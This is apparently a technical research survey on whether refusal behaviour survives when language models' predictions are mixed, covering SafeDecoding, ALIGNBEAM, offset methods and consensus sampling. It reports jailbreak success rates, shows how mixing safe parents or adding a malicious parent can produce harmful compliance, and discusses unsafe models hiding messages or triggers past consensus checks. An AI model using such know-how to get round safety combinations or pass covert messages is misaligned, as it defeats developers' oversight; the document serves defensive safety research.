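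Updating the weights soon makes one parent dominate the mixture. If A gives each token twice the probability that B does, weights that start equal reach odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in A's favor after ten tokens. From then on, the mixture's predictions are almost the same as A's, so it loses most of the benefit of combining the parents at every step.

The equivalence also holds only for sampling. The weights are still equal at the first token because there is no earlier text, so in the second example, a decoder that picked the most probable token would still choose "Sure".

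### Rescaling at each token or over whole responses

Logit mixing can also be applied to whole responses. This version raises each parent's probability for a complete response to the power of that parent's share, multiplies the results, and rescales once at the end. That rescaling needs a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute exactly, whereas rescaling at each token needs only a sum over the vocabulary.

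The two versions can differ widely in risk. If we replace the zeros in the third example with probabilities of 0.1%, each parent's risk becomes 0.1%. We need nonzero probabilities because a product in which every term is zero can't be rescaled.

| Response | Parent A | Parent B | Rescaled at each token | Rescaled over whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal that opens with "Sorry" | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% | 94% |
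| "Sure, but I can't help" | 99.8% | 0.0001% | 25% | 3% |
| "Sure," and harmful instructions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% | 3% |

After "Sorry", the parents agree on how to continue, so the square roots of the products of their probabilities add up to one. After "Sure,", they disagree, and the square roots add up to only 0.063. Rescaling at each token raises that total back to one, so the disagreement no longer makes responses that begin with "Sure," less likely. Rescaling only over whole responses keeps the total low, and both responses that begin with "Sure," become unlikely. The risk of an unsafe response is then still 30 times that of either parent, but far below the 25% that results from rescaling at each token.

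*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) shows why token-level mixing is convenient. A model's logits differ from its log probabilities only by a constant that depends on the text so far and not on the next token, so the constant doesn't affect comparisons between tokens that could follow the same text. But how much the product needs rescaling can vary from one text to another, as it does after "Sorry" and "Sure,". In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) combine trained models in this way to predict the result of further training. Their theory concerns complete responses, but their decoder works token by token. They note that the two are similar only in special cases where the rescaling does not depend on the generated text.

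Token-by-token averaging and multiplying differ from their whole-response versions for different reasons. Getting a next-token prediction from a whole-response mixture requires ruling out responses that don't match the text so far, then adding up the probabilities of the remaining responses that share a next token. As Dietrich and List describe, averaging gives the same result whether one adds up probabilities before or after combining them, but not whether one rules out possibilities before or after. The reverse is true of multiplying.

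Chan and colleagues approximate whole-response mixtures with *sequential Monte Carlo*, a method that writes several candidate responses in parallel. At each step, it extends every unfinished candidate by one token, then multiplies that candidate's weight by the token's combined score from the parents and divides it by the method's probability of proposing that token. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method draws a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, which tends to copy high-weight candidates and drop low-weight ones.

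In the toy example, about half the candidates would open with "Sure,". At the next step, their weights would fall to about 6% of the others' because the parents disagree on how to continue. This would reduce the risk from 25% to 3%. If the method uses a weighted average instead of a product, its update follows the formula for per-response mixing.

The result approaches the exact whole-response mixture as the number of candidates grows, but each extra candidate requires more computation. Chan and colleagues used ten in most of their experiments. For products, closer approximations usually coincided with more accurate answers. They tested tasks such as mathematics and database queries but did not test refusals.

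Whole-response rescaling does not help in the first toy example. If each opening token leads to only one response, choosing the opening is the same as choosing the response, so the mixture still complies half the time.

The whole-response product can even make a safe mixture unsafe. Suppose both parents refuse 98% of the time with the same opening, but their refusals contain ten places with a choice of two words. At each place, A prefers one word by 90% to 10%, and B prefers the other by the same margin. The remaining 2% goes to a harmful response that both parents word identically. Token-level logit mixing rescales the probabilities at every word, so it still complies 2% of the time. In the whole-response product, each choice leaves only 2√(0.9 × 0.1), or 60%, of the refusals' probability. After ten choices, the refusals have 0.6% left against the harmful response's 2%, so after rescaling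 the mixture complies 77% of the time.

Harmful responses also vary in wording, so the outcome depends on whether the parents differ more in how they refuse or in how they comply. Shallow alignment could make a harmful response more likely. If two parents come from the same untuned model and safety training hardly changed their predictions for later tokens in harmful responses, they may still continue harmful text in similar words, even if they learned to refuse in different words.

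## What experiments on mixed decoding show

Most experiments that mix predictions for safety pair a safer model, called the *guide*, with one that complies with many harmful requests. They show that a guide can transfer its refusals to another model. Far fewer experiments test whether refusals survive when every parent model already refuses harmful requests.

### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) mixed a chat model with a copy of itself that had extra refusal training. They gave the chat model 36 harmful requests, kept the responses that GPT-4 recognised as refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on at most 72 of them. They used the model's own refusals because training on public datasets often makes the two models favour different first tokens.

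For each of the first two tokens, SafeDecoding ranks the tokens by probability in both models and goes down the rankings until at least five tokens appear in both. It then gives each shared token v the score

score(v) = p(v) + α(p′(v) − p(v))

where p is the chat model's probability and p′ is the safety specialist's. An α of 0.5 would give the average of the two, and an α of 1 would give the specialist alone. Xu and colleagues used 3, which goes well past the specialist. Suppose the chat model gives "Sure" 80% and "I" 10%, and the specialist gives them 50% and 40%. Both models prefer "Sure", but its score is −0.1 and the score of "I" is 1.0, so SafeDecoding begins a refusal. From the third token on, the chat model writes alone.

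The table shows attack success rates for four ways of disguising harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B alone | Its specialist alone | Vicuna-7B with SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-chat alone | Llama-2-7B-chat with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

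On Vicuna, the mixture was at least as safe as the specialist against all four attacks. It scored 6.63 out of 10 on a conversation test, close to Vicuna's 6.70. The specialist, which refused many harmless requests, scored 3.46. Generation took 3% to 7% longer.

These rates probably make the mixture look safer than it was. Xu and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, but they report that 31 of 250 responses began with a refusal and then complied. For Guanaco, another chat model, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating GPT-4 gave the responses fell only from 4.34 to 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method also worked less well on Dolphin, an uncensored model with few refusals to amplify, which still complied with 66% of plain harmful requests, down from 90%.

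Later systems change what happens when the two models disagree. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) guided Llama-2-13B-chat with a model less than a tenth of its size, trained to refuse even after a response has begun harmfully. SafeDecoding's formula did not work well for this pair. A large α made the large model worse at mathematics, and a small α left it vulnerable to an attack that supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful response. The system therefore tracks how often the mixture accepts the tokens that the small model proposes. When the mixture accepts most of them, the request is probably harmless, and the system chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. When it rejects many, the system chooses from either model's top tokens, so a refusal token stays available even if the large model ranks it low.

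*SafeThinker* (2026) describes the same weakness in lists of shared tokens, which may exclude the specialist's refusals when the models disagree strongly. It lets the specialist override the other model in such cases. The weakness could matter more for two safe parents that refuse in different words. In the first toy example, the parents' shortest possible shared list contains only "Sure".

### ALIGNBEAM

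SafeDecoding requires both models to use the same vocabulary. ALIGNBEAM, built by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), avoids this by converting tokens to text. At each mixed step, it takes the guide's 50 most likely tokens, converts each to text, and looks up that text in the other model's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, its score is

score(v) = α × (guide's probability) + (1 − α) × (other model's probability).

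ALIGNBEAM then rescales the scores to add up to one. By default, it drops any text that needs several tokens, which affects about 12% of the guide's tokens when the models come from different families. Other ways of matching vocabularies can produce serious mismatches. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) describes an earlier method that matched "equation" with "align".

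Chawla and colleagues call this logit mixing, but the formula averages probabilities. It also differs from ordinary probability mixing because a token outside the guide's top 50 can't be chosen, however small α is.

ALIGNBEAM starts three candidate responses from the three highest-scoring first tokens. It extends each one greedily, usually to six mixed tokens, and the guided model then finishes it alone. A small judge model picks the safest candidate. The guide influences only the opening because most of the benefit comes from there. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B by itself refused 16.6% of requests from two standard sets. It refused 89.1% with three mixed steps and 93.0% with 20.

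Increasing the mixing weight also has most of its effect at low values. In a separate test with six mixed steps, refusals rose to 38.0% at an α of 0.10, 75.8% at 0.25 and 91.0% at 0.50, then stayed at 90.4% at 0.75. One likely reason is that guides strongly prefer one opening. *SDialog* (2025) reports an agent that gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response to harmful requests. If a guide does the same, another token can score higher than "I" at an α of 0.5 only if the other model gives that token a probability of about 0.9 or more. At an α of 0.25, a probability of about 0.3 can be enough.

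Chawla and colleagues tested five models with low or uneven refusal rates, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the guide for each. Three were specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two were untuned. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models refused, with refusals identified by stock phrases.

| Model | HarmBench, alone | HarmBench, mixed | AdvBench, alone | AdvBench, mixed | WildJailbreak, alone | WildJailbreak, mixed |
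|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 16.8% | 78.4% | 40.2% | 91.7% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 23.4% | 79.6% | 29.6% | 94.8% | 42.7% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 12.6% | 63.5% | 11.2% | 80.6% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 15.0% | 79.6% | 17.5% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 61.7% | 80.8% | 91.9% | 95.8% | 16.1% | 20.9% |

The guide transferred its refusals of plain harmful requests to all five models, but it helped much less on WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts disguise the harmful request. The finance model refused fewer of these prompts than it did without the guide. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it was refusing in words that their list of refusal phrases missed. However, the share of responses that a judge model rated safe also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. The mathematics model needed 20 mixed steps, because with six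 it tended to refuse and then answer anyway.

Mixing also made the models refuse more harmless requests. For the untuned Llama, the rate rose from 10% to 26% on one test and from 11.0% to 22.3% on another. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods like this often change responses that would have been safe anyway. It proposes filtering tokens by a safety score, with a threshold that limits the probability of an unnecessary change.

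The effect on skill is less certain than the published figures suggest. The mathematics model's accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%, but Chawla and colleagues measured this with a single candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the guide. The safety results come from the three-candidate version, which took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unmixed model. For Llama, the average time per response rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. A version with one candidate and three mixed steps took about twice as long as the unmixed model and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain.

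Starting every response with a fixed refusal phrase, a much simpler method, worked about as well as ALIGNBEAM on the untuned Llama. It gave refusal rates of 82.0% on HarmBench and 97.7% on AdvBench, with slightly more refusals of harmless requests than ALIGNBEAM. This suggests that for a model with little safety training, much of the benefit may come from the opening words of the response.

### Adding a difference between small models

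Offset methods use two small models, one tuned and one untuned, to guide a large model. At each step, they add the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's:

z(v) = z_large(v) + λ(z_tuned(v) − z_untuned(v))

After softmax, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small models' probabilities, raised to the power λ. It is similar to adding a task vector, but to predictions instead of weights. Suppose the large model's margin between refusing and complying is −1, so it refuses 27% of the time. If tuning raised the small model's margin from −2 to +3, adding the whole difference raises the large model's margin to +4 and its refusal rate to 98%. Averaging the large model's logits with the tuned small model's would raise the margin only to +1 and the refusal rate to 73%.

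Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* that this approach achieved up to 73% of the helpfulness gained by fine-tuning the large model directly. Reversing the sign in the same arithmetic can weaken a safe model's refusals.

Chawla and colleagues recently compared the effects on harmlessness. They guided the untuned Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5 chat models of two sizes. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe.

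| Method | HarmBench, guide with 7 billion weights | WildJailbreak, guide with 7 billion weights | HarmBench, guide with 0.5 billion weights | WildJailbreak, guide with 0.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 47.3% | 20.1% | 47.3% | 20.1% |
| Offset | 88.6% | 31.5% | 62.3% | 22.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 87.4% | 32.4% | 59.3% | 27.2% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 98.2% | 35.1% | 80.2% | 38.6% |

The smaller guide is the better test of the offset idea because, with the larger guide, the large model and the untuned "small" model can be the same model. Their logits then cancel at a λ of 1, leaving only the guide's. With the smaller guide, the offset raised the share of safe responses on HarmBench by 15 percentage points but had almost no effect on WildJailbreak. ALIGNBEAM did better in every column, but with the smaller guide it refused 62.8% of harmless requests on one test, compared with 41.1%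 with the larger guide.

### When all the parents have had safety training

Few experiments seem to directly test mixtures whose parents all refuse. The closest is a side experiment in which Chawla and colleagues used ALIGNBEAM to mix Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, with the usual Qwen guide. They also mixed the guide with a version of this Llama fine-tuned on conversations about wealth management. The table again shows the percentage of responses judged safe.

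| Test | Requests | Llama chat model alone | Llama chat model mixed | Fine-tuned version alone | Fine-tuned version mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 167 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 62 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 440 | 83.6% | 86.1% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 1,315 | 62.2% | 52.0% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

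On the first four tests, mixing hardly changed the chat model's safety and usually improved the fine-tuned version's. On WildJailbreak, mixing made both less safe, by 10 and 18 points, which is far more than chance would explain with 1,315 requests. These mixtures therefore fail the strongest standard, which requires a combination to be no riskier than its safest parent. Chawla and colleagues think the guide disrupted Llama's reasoning about longer prompts.

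The paper does not report how the guide scored alone, so it is unclear whether the mixtures also fail the weaker standards. If 42% of the guide's responses to WildJailbreak were safe, the chat model's mixture would match the average of its parents. If more than 52% were safe, the mixture would be riskier than both parents. The guide's mixtures with the five less safe models scored between 26% and 41% on this test, which suggests that the guide may also score low on it.

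The experiment also needs repeating. The paper reports that the mixed chat model refused 35.6% of AdvBench requests in one table and 99.0% in another. Fine-tuning on wealth management made the chat model 19 points safer on WildJailbreak, which is odd.

Some SafeDecoding experiments also used only parents with safety training. Llama-2-7B-chat and its specialist both refuse, and their mixture was safer than Llama-2 alone, but the two models are near-copies. Xu and colleagues also paired Llama-2 with a specialist made from Vicuna, and none of the four attacks succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. However, they had trained this specialist on responses from several models so that its wording would suit all of them, which makes the parents less likely to refuse in different words. Neither experiment tested an average, because both used an α of 3.

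Differences in the first word may be rare anyway. In *GradShield* (2026), the most common first word in response to harmful prompts was "I" for all three aligned models, much like the two that Qi and colleagues tested.

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that combining more models can make up for shallower safety training in each. They assume in their mathematical model that a response never becomes harmful once it contains a refusal. This assumption failed under SafeDecoding and ALIGNBEAM, where some responses refused and then complied.

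Other work on combining several capable models leaves the question open. Yun and colleagues mixed chat models to improve skill, not safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a safety test of three-model groups, but the models voted on complete answers to medical questions.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would combine parent models that comply with very few harmful requests but learned to refuse in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of an untuned model with written reasoning and another with preference optimisation, and these would make a good first pair. They share a vocabulary, so translation errors could not cause a bad result. A second pair could come from different developers, and a third could be two fine-tuned versions of one aligned model. If risk rose in the first two pairs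 but not in the third, differences in safety training would be the likely cause.

For each pair, the experimenters would vary the first parent's share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The runs at 0 and 1 would measure each parent alone on the same prompts, which the Llama and Qwen experiment did not report. The experimenters would mix the parents at every token of the response, averaging probabilities in some runs and logits in others. They would not weight any guide above 1 or use a judge to choose among candidates. They would test both sampling and greedy decoding, because when the parents favor different refusal tokens, a greedy mixture can comply even though both parents refuse. Per-response mixing would serve as a baseline and need no further runs, because its risk is the average of the parents' risks.

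The prompts should include plain, disguised and harmless requests. Each parent model should also continue openings that the other wrote, to test whether it can finish them safely. A judge should read complete responses, and the experimenters should report the risk for each prompt as well as the average.

Detecting a small increase in risk can take thousands of samples. Reliably distinguishing a 2% risk from a 1% risk takes about 2,300 independent responses from each system. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that depends less on chance. They build a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed length, use a judge to label how each branch ends, and compute the probability of reaching a harmful ending. They tested four chat models on 100 harmful requests and found that a model can refuse in a sampled response while still giving harmful continuations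 a substantial probability. Using this measure on a mixture and each of its parents could reveal an increase in risk even if every sampled response was a refusal.

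## Guarantees from agreement between models

Some ways of combining models have proven guarantees about risk, provided they combine the probabilities of complete responses. Mixing at every token breaks these proofs because each parent has to continue text that another wrote. The simplest method with such a guarantee is per-response mixing. For every prompt and every unsafe set U, its risk is exactly w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, the average of the parents' risks weighted by their shares.

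Because this is an equality, a parent with share w and risk r always adds wr to the mixture's risk. If three parents have equal shares and risks of 0.1%, 0.1% and 100%, the mixture's risk is 33.4%. With equal shares, it takes 99 safe parents to bring a fully unsafe parent's contribution down to 1%. A rule that favours responses on which the parents agree might do better, since an unsafe parent's responses would then need support from the others.

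### What a product can guarantee

Whole-response logit mixing is one such rule. For two parents, the first with share w, it gives

q(y) = p₁(y)^w × p₂(y)^(1−w) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Z measures overlap. It is 1 if the parents are identical and 0 if they have no response in common.

Hölder's inequality limits how much of the numerator can fall in the unsafe set:

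Σ p₁(y)^w p₂(y)^(1−w) ≤ r₁^w r₂^(1−w), summed over y in U.

The proof uses the fact that a^w b^(1−w) is at most wa + (1−w)b for any two numbers a and b that are not negative. Put a = p₁(y)/r₁ and b = p₂(y)/r₂, and add up over U. The right-hand side comes to w + (1−w), which is 1, and multiplying through by r₁^w r₂^(1−w) gives the inequality. Dividing by Z then gives the bound:

risk ≤ r₁^w r₂^(1−w) / Z.

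With equal shares, the numerator is the geometric mean √(r₁r₂), which is far below the average when one parent is much safer than the other. For risks of 0.1% and 60%, the average is 30% and the geometric mean is 2.4%. If Z is 0.5, the product's risk is at most 4.9%.

A small Z can cancel this advantage, as it does in the example with three opening tokens. Parent A opens with "I" 98% of the time, "Sorry" 0.01% and "Sure" 1.99%, and parent B has the figures for "I" and "Sorry" swapped. Suppose each opening leads to only one response, and "Sure" leads to the harmful one. Both parents have a risk of 0.0199, so the geometric mean is also 0.0199. Z is 2√(0.98 × 0.0001) + 0.0199, or 0.0397. The bound is therefore 0.0199/0.0397, or about 0.50, which equals the mixture's actual rate of compliance. Both parents refuse about 98% of the time, but they usually refuse with different responses, so their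 overlap is small and about half of it comes from the harmful response.

Dividing by Z lets a malicious parent make the mixture unsafe. Suppose a safe parent gives the only harmful response a probability of one in a million, and the other parent always gives that response. Every other response then has a product of zero, so after rescaling the mixture always returns the harmful one. The bound allows this because √(0.000001 × 1) and Z are both 0.001, which makes the bound 1.

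### Agreement as copyright protection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used agreement between models against a different harm, the copying of protected works from the training data. They split the data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models has never seen it and could reproduce it only by chance. The combined model then uses the lower of the two probabilities:

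q(y) = min(p₁(y), p₂(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ min(p₁(y), p₂(y)) over all outputs.

This Z is one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so q(y) is at most p₁(y)/Z and at most p₂(y)/Z. Adding up over any set of outputs gives

risk ≤ min(r₁, r₂) / Z.

The numerator is now the risk of the safer parent alone. Vyas and colleagues also prove a similar but weaker bound for the rescaled geometric mean, which is logit mixing with equal shares. Chan and colleagues show that the rescaled minimum has the smallest worst-case ratio to any model's own probabilities among all distributions that can be built from a set of models.

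In one of Vyas and colleagues' examples, each of two models outputs a different memorised work half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution they share. Per-response mixing would copy one of the two works half the time. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for each work, because only one model ever produces it, so the combined model never copies either. The normalising constant Z is one half.

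Computing Z is rarely possible for long outputs, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a version that draws an output from a model trained on all the data, and discards it if that model gives it more than 2^k times the probability that either model trained on half the data does. They tested this on a standard set of small images, plus many copies of two extra pictures. With k set to 500, the method kept 96.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 sampled images matched the extra pictures. The guarantee limits the chance of producing a particular image to about 2^501 times the chance of producing it without having seen it. Vyas and colleagues estimate the latter at about 2^−7680, so the limit on exact copying is below 2^−7000.

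The same arithmetic gives a much weaker guarantee for refusals. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, dividing by a Z of 0.02 gives 100%, which leaves no guarantee. In the three-token example, Z for the minimum is 0.0201, which is why the rescaled minimum nearly always complies.

Rescaling can also defeat copyright protection. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that for some training methods, the combined model reproduces a work word for word from a prompt that describes only the work's ideas. Cohen's construction includes a lookup table, so the model that saw the work returns it with certainty for that prompt. The minimum of the models' probabilities is therefore zero for every other output, as with the malicious parent above. Vyas and colleagues' theorem still holds, but Z is so small for this prompt that the bound is meaningless.

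### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the system return no answer instead of rescaling. Their method, *consensus sampling*, takes n models and two settings, s and R. The first is the number of models the developer assumes to be safe, without knowing which ones, and the second is the number of rounds.

1. Pick one of the n models at random and let it write a complete response y.
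2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all n, and return y with that probability.
4. If step 3 rejects y, start a new round. After R rejections, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, the method always accepts a response that all three give the same probability. If one model gives a response a probability of one in a thousand and the other two give it one in a billion, the method accepts it about three times in a million.

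The guarantee has a short proof. Write f(y) for the average of all n probabilities and g(y) for the average of the s lowest. A round proposes y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). Now take the s models with the lowest risks. Their average probability for y can't be lower than g(y), because g(y) averages the s lowest values for that particular response. Adding up over U, one round returns a harmful response with a probability no higher than the average risk of those s models. There are at most R rounds, so

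risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models).

The proof requires no assumptions about the other n − s models, overlap, or what U contains. A malicious model can influence which responses get through, but it can't raise the risk above this limit.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the combination is no riskier than its safest parent on any prompt, which is the strongest standard for safety surviving a combination. With s = n and R = 1, the method accepts every response and becomes per-response mixing, so a developer who trusts every parent has little reason to tolerate abstentions.

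The three-token example shows how weak a correct guarantee can be. The table gives the results for s = 1, where g(y) is the lower of the two parents' probabilities.

| Rounds | Abstains | Refuses | Complies | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.02% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 0.2% | 18.2% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 0.9% | 86.0% | None |

With one round, the method abstains 98% of the time and complies 2%, so it is exactly as risky as each parent model. But 99% of the responses it returns are harmful, because the parents agree on the harmful response and disagree on how to refuse. With more rounds, the method approaches the rescaled minimum.

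Abstaining on a harmful request is as good as refusing it. But models also word their answers to harmless requests differently, and abstaining then leaves the user with no answer.

### How often the method abstains

Each round returns a response with probability Z = Σ g(y), so the method abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. If most of the models are safe, the rest can't make Z arbitrarily small. Suppose two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, meaning that the lower of their two probabilities for each response adds up to 0.2 over all responses. For any response, the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least the lower safe one, because only the third model's probability can be below both safe ones. The average of the two lowest, g(y), is therefore at least half the lower safe probability. Adding this up over all responses gives a Z of at least 0.1, so the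 method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

That comes to 35% for ten rounds and just under 10% for 22 rounds. With 22 rounds, the limit on risk is 22 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible, since any other method either abstains more often or has a higher worst-case ratio of its risk to that of the s safest models. They also note that s = 1 gives no protection against constant abstention, because one malicious model can assign zero probability to everything the others would write.

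Consensus sampling was tested on hidden messages in images, a harm that inspecting the image may not reveal. Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that produces images as sequences of tokens, generated pictures for 30 short prompts. Two sources used the model normally, and a third used it to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

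Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, and the result follows almost entirely from the set-up. The two normal sources were the same model with the same prompt, so they overlapped completely. The third gave a probability of one to its own picture and zero to every other picture. For an ordinary picture, the two lowest probabilities are therefore zero and p, which makes Z one half. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the four measured rates are within sampling error of these. The experiment confirms that the method works as designed when safe models agree, but it does not show that separately trained models agree often enough.

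### Long responses

Overlap tends to shrink as responses get longer. Suppose two safe models differ only in style. Wherever two wordings are equally good, one model picks the first 60% of the time and the other picks it 40%. Their overlap is 80% for a response with one such choice, but only about 4% for a response with 100 independent choices. With s = 1, getting the abstention rate below 10% would then take 52 rounds, which multiplies the limit on risk by 52.

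Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate halves of a collection of web text and applied the rescaled minimum at each token. For models with 350 million weights, the factor 1/Z averaged 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, the total factor for a 100-token response would be 2^22.8, or about seven million. A factor that large is tolerable for copying, because a model that had never seen a 100-token passage would typically give it a probability of around 2^−320, but it makes the guarantee useless for a harm that occurs 1% of the time. Models with 125 million weights averaged 0.508 bits per token, so overlap may improve with scale.

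Style differences may accumulate more slowly than this suggests. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model often follows the punctuation convention already used in a text, even one it would rarely choose, so one early difference need not lead to many more. Models' short answers also overlap more than their essays do, and their yes-or-no decisions overlap most.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that developers could also increase overlap by giving a small, trusted model short hints from several large ones, so that all the candidate responses come from similar distributions. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of one. The method then abstains much less often, but the limit on risk rises by the same factor.

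*Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule at each token to stop one model's hidden traits from passing to another that trains on its output. Because the rule compares single tokens, the reference models don't need to agree on a whole response, but they may still have no likely next token in common. In one test with two reference models, this caused the rule to abstain in the middle of an animal's name or just after it.

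### Repeated prompts

All these bounds apply to one prompt at a time, so the chance of at least one harmful response can still grow with each attempt.

Hidden information can also accumulate across responses. Kalai and colleagues prove that with R rounds, the unsafe models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each response beyond what the safe models would reveal anyway. The limit is 2.3 bits for four rounds. Each card number in the image experiment took 67 bits, so an attacker would need at least 29 responses to extract one.

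Cohen proves that a model can meet Vyas and colleagues' definition of copyright protection for every prompt, even with an arbitrarily small limit, and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data by asking enough questions. To fix this, Cohen defines protection over everything a user does with a model instead of over single prompts. Nobody seems to have done the same for consensus sampling, and Kalai and colleagues leave longer interactions and agents to future work.

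### Weaknesses that the parents share

Consensus sampling keeps any weakness that all the combined models share. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with most of Ma and colleagues' reworded requests, so a guarantee relative to these two models offers little protection against such requests. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to do better against hidden triggers. The bound holds if s models behave safely when the trigger appears, so an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than n − s of the n models.

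Evidence from factual questions suggests that models share many mistakes.

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
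- *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time on two sets of harder questions, one in science and one across many subjects.

Compliance with harmful requests may be either more or less correlated across models than factual errors are. But we can't assume that models from different developers fail independently, and requiring more of them to agree doesn't prevent a failure they all share.

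The size of the parents' risks matters too. In a talk about his work with colleagues, Adam Kalai guessed that attackers might succeed against current models about 5% of the time, and said that a guarantee of ten times that is not very useful. The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as a hidden message or a deliberately planted flaw in code. If a safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing one, the risk stays below one in a million even after 1,000 rounds.

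The developer also has to choose s correctly. If s is 2 but only one of three models is safe, the average risk of the safest two includes the risk of an unsafe model. If the three models have risks of 0.1%, 100% and 100%, the limit is about 50% for a single round.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, try to eliminate abstention. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected responses. If every round fails, it takes the rejected responses that had the highest chance of acceptance, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the models give it, then returns the response with the largest total.

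The system always answers, but the guarantee changes. Cui and colleagues prove that

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns a harmful response. They argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, which leaves a risk of at most n times the safe models' average, provided that R is no larger than n.

The bound is correct, but the second term is negligible only if Z stays well above 1/R. Cui and colleagues show only that Z is greater than zero. They also increase the number of models along with R, and adding models can reduce Z. If Z equals 1/R, for example, the factor (1 − Z)^R approaches 37% as R grows. Their experiments suggest that the term is large. The factor is the probability that every round fails. Ordinary consensus sampling abstains when that happens, and it abstained 72% of the time in their main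 tests.

With one round, the new method offers no protection because it returns the first response whether or not it passes the test. Its risk is then the simple average of the parents' risks.

If the new rule were applied to the image experiment, it could return a hidden number. When every round has failed, the final step favours the response with the highest probability from any single source, because n − s is 1. The third source gives its own picture a probability of one, so that picture is selected whenever it reaches the final step. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the system would return a hidden number 33% of the time with one round, 22% with two, 9% with three and 4% with four. Ordinary consensus sampling would almost never return one and would abstain instead.

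No other final step could fix this in general. If three models have no responses in common, a system that must always answer has to take at least a third of its answers from one model's responses or return something that no model would write. If that model is the unsafe one and all its responses are harmful, the risk is at least a third, even though both safe models have a risk of zero. A small amount of overlap changes these numbers only slightly. More generally, Kalai and colleagues' result on the best possible trade-off shows that a method that never abstains has a worst-case multiplier of at least 1/Z.

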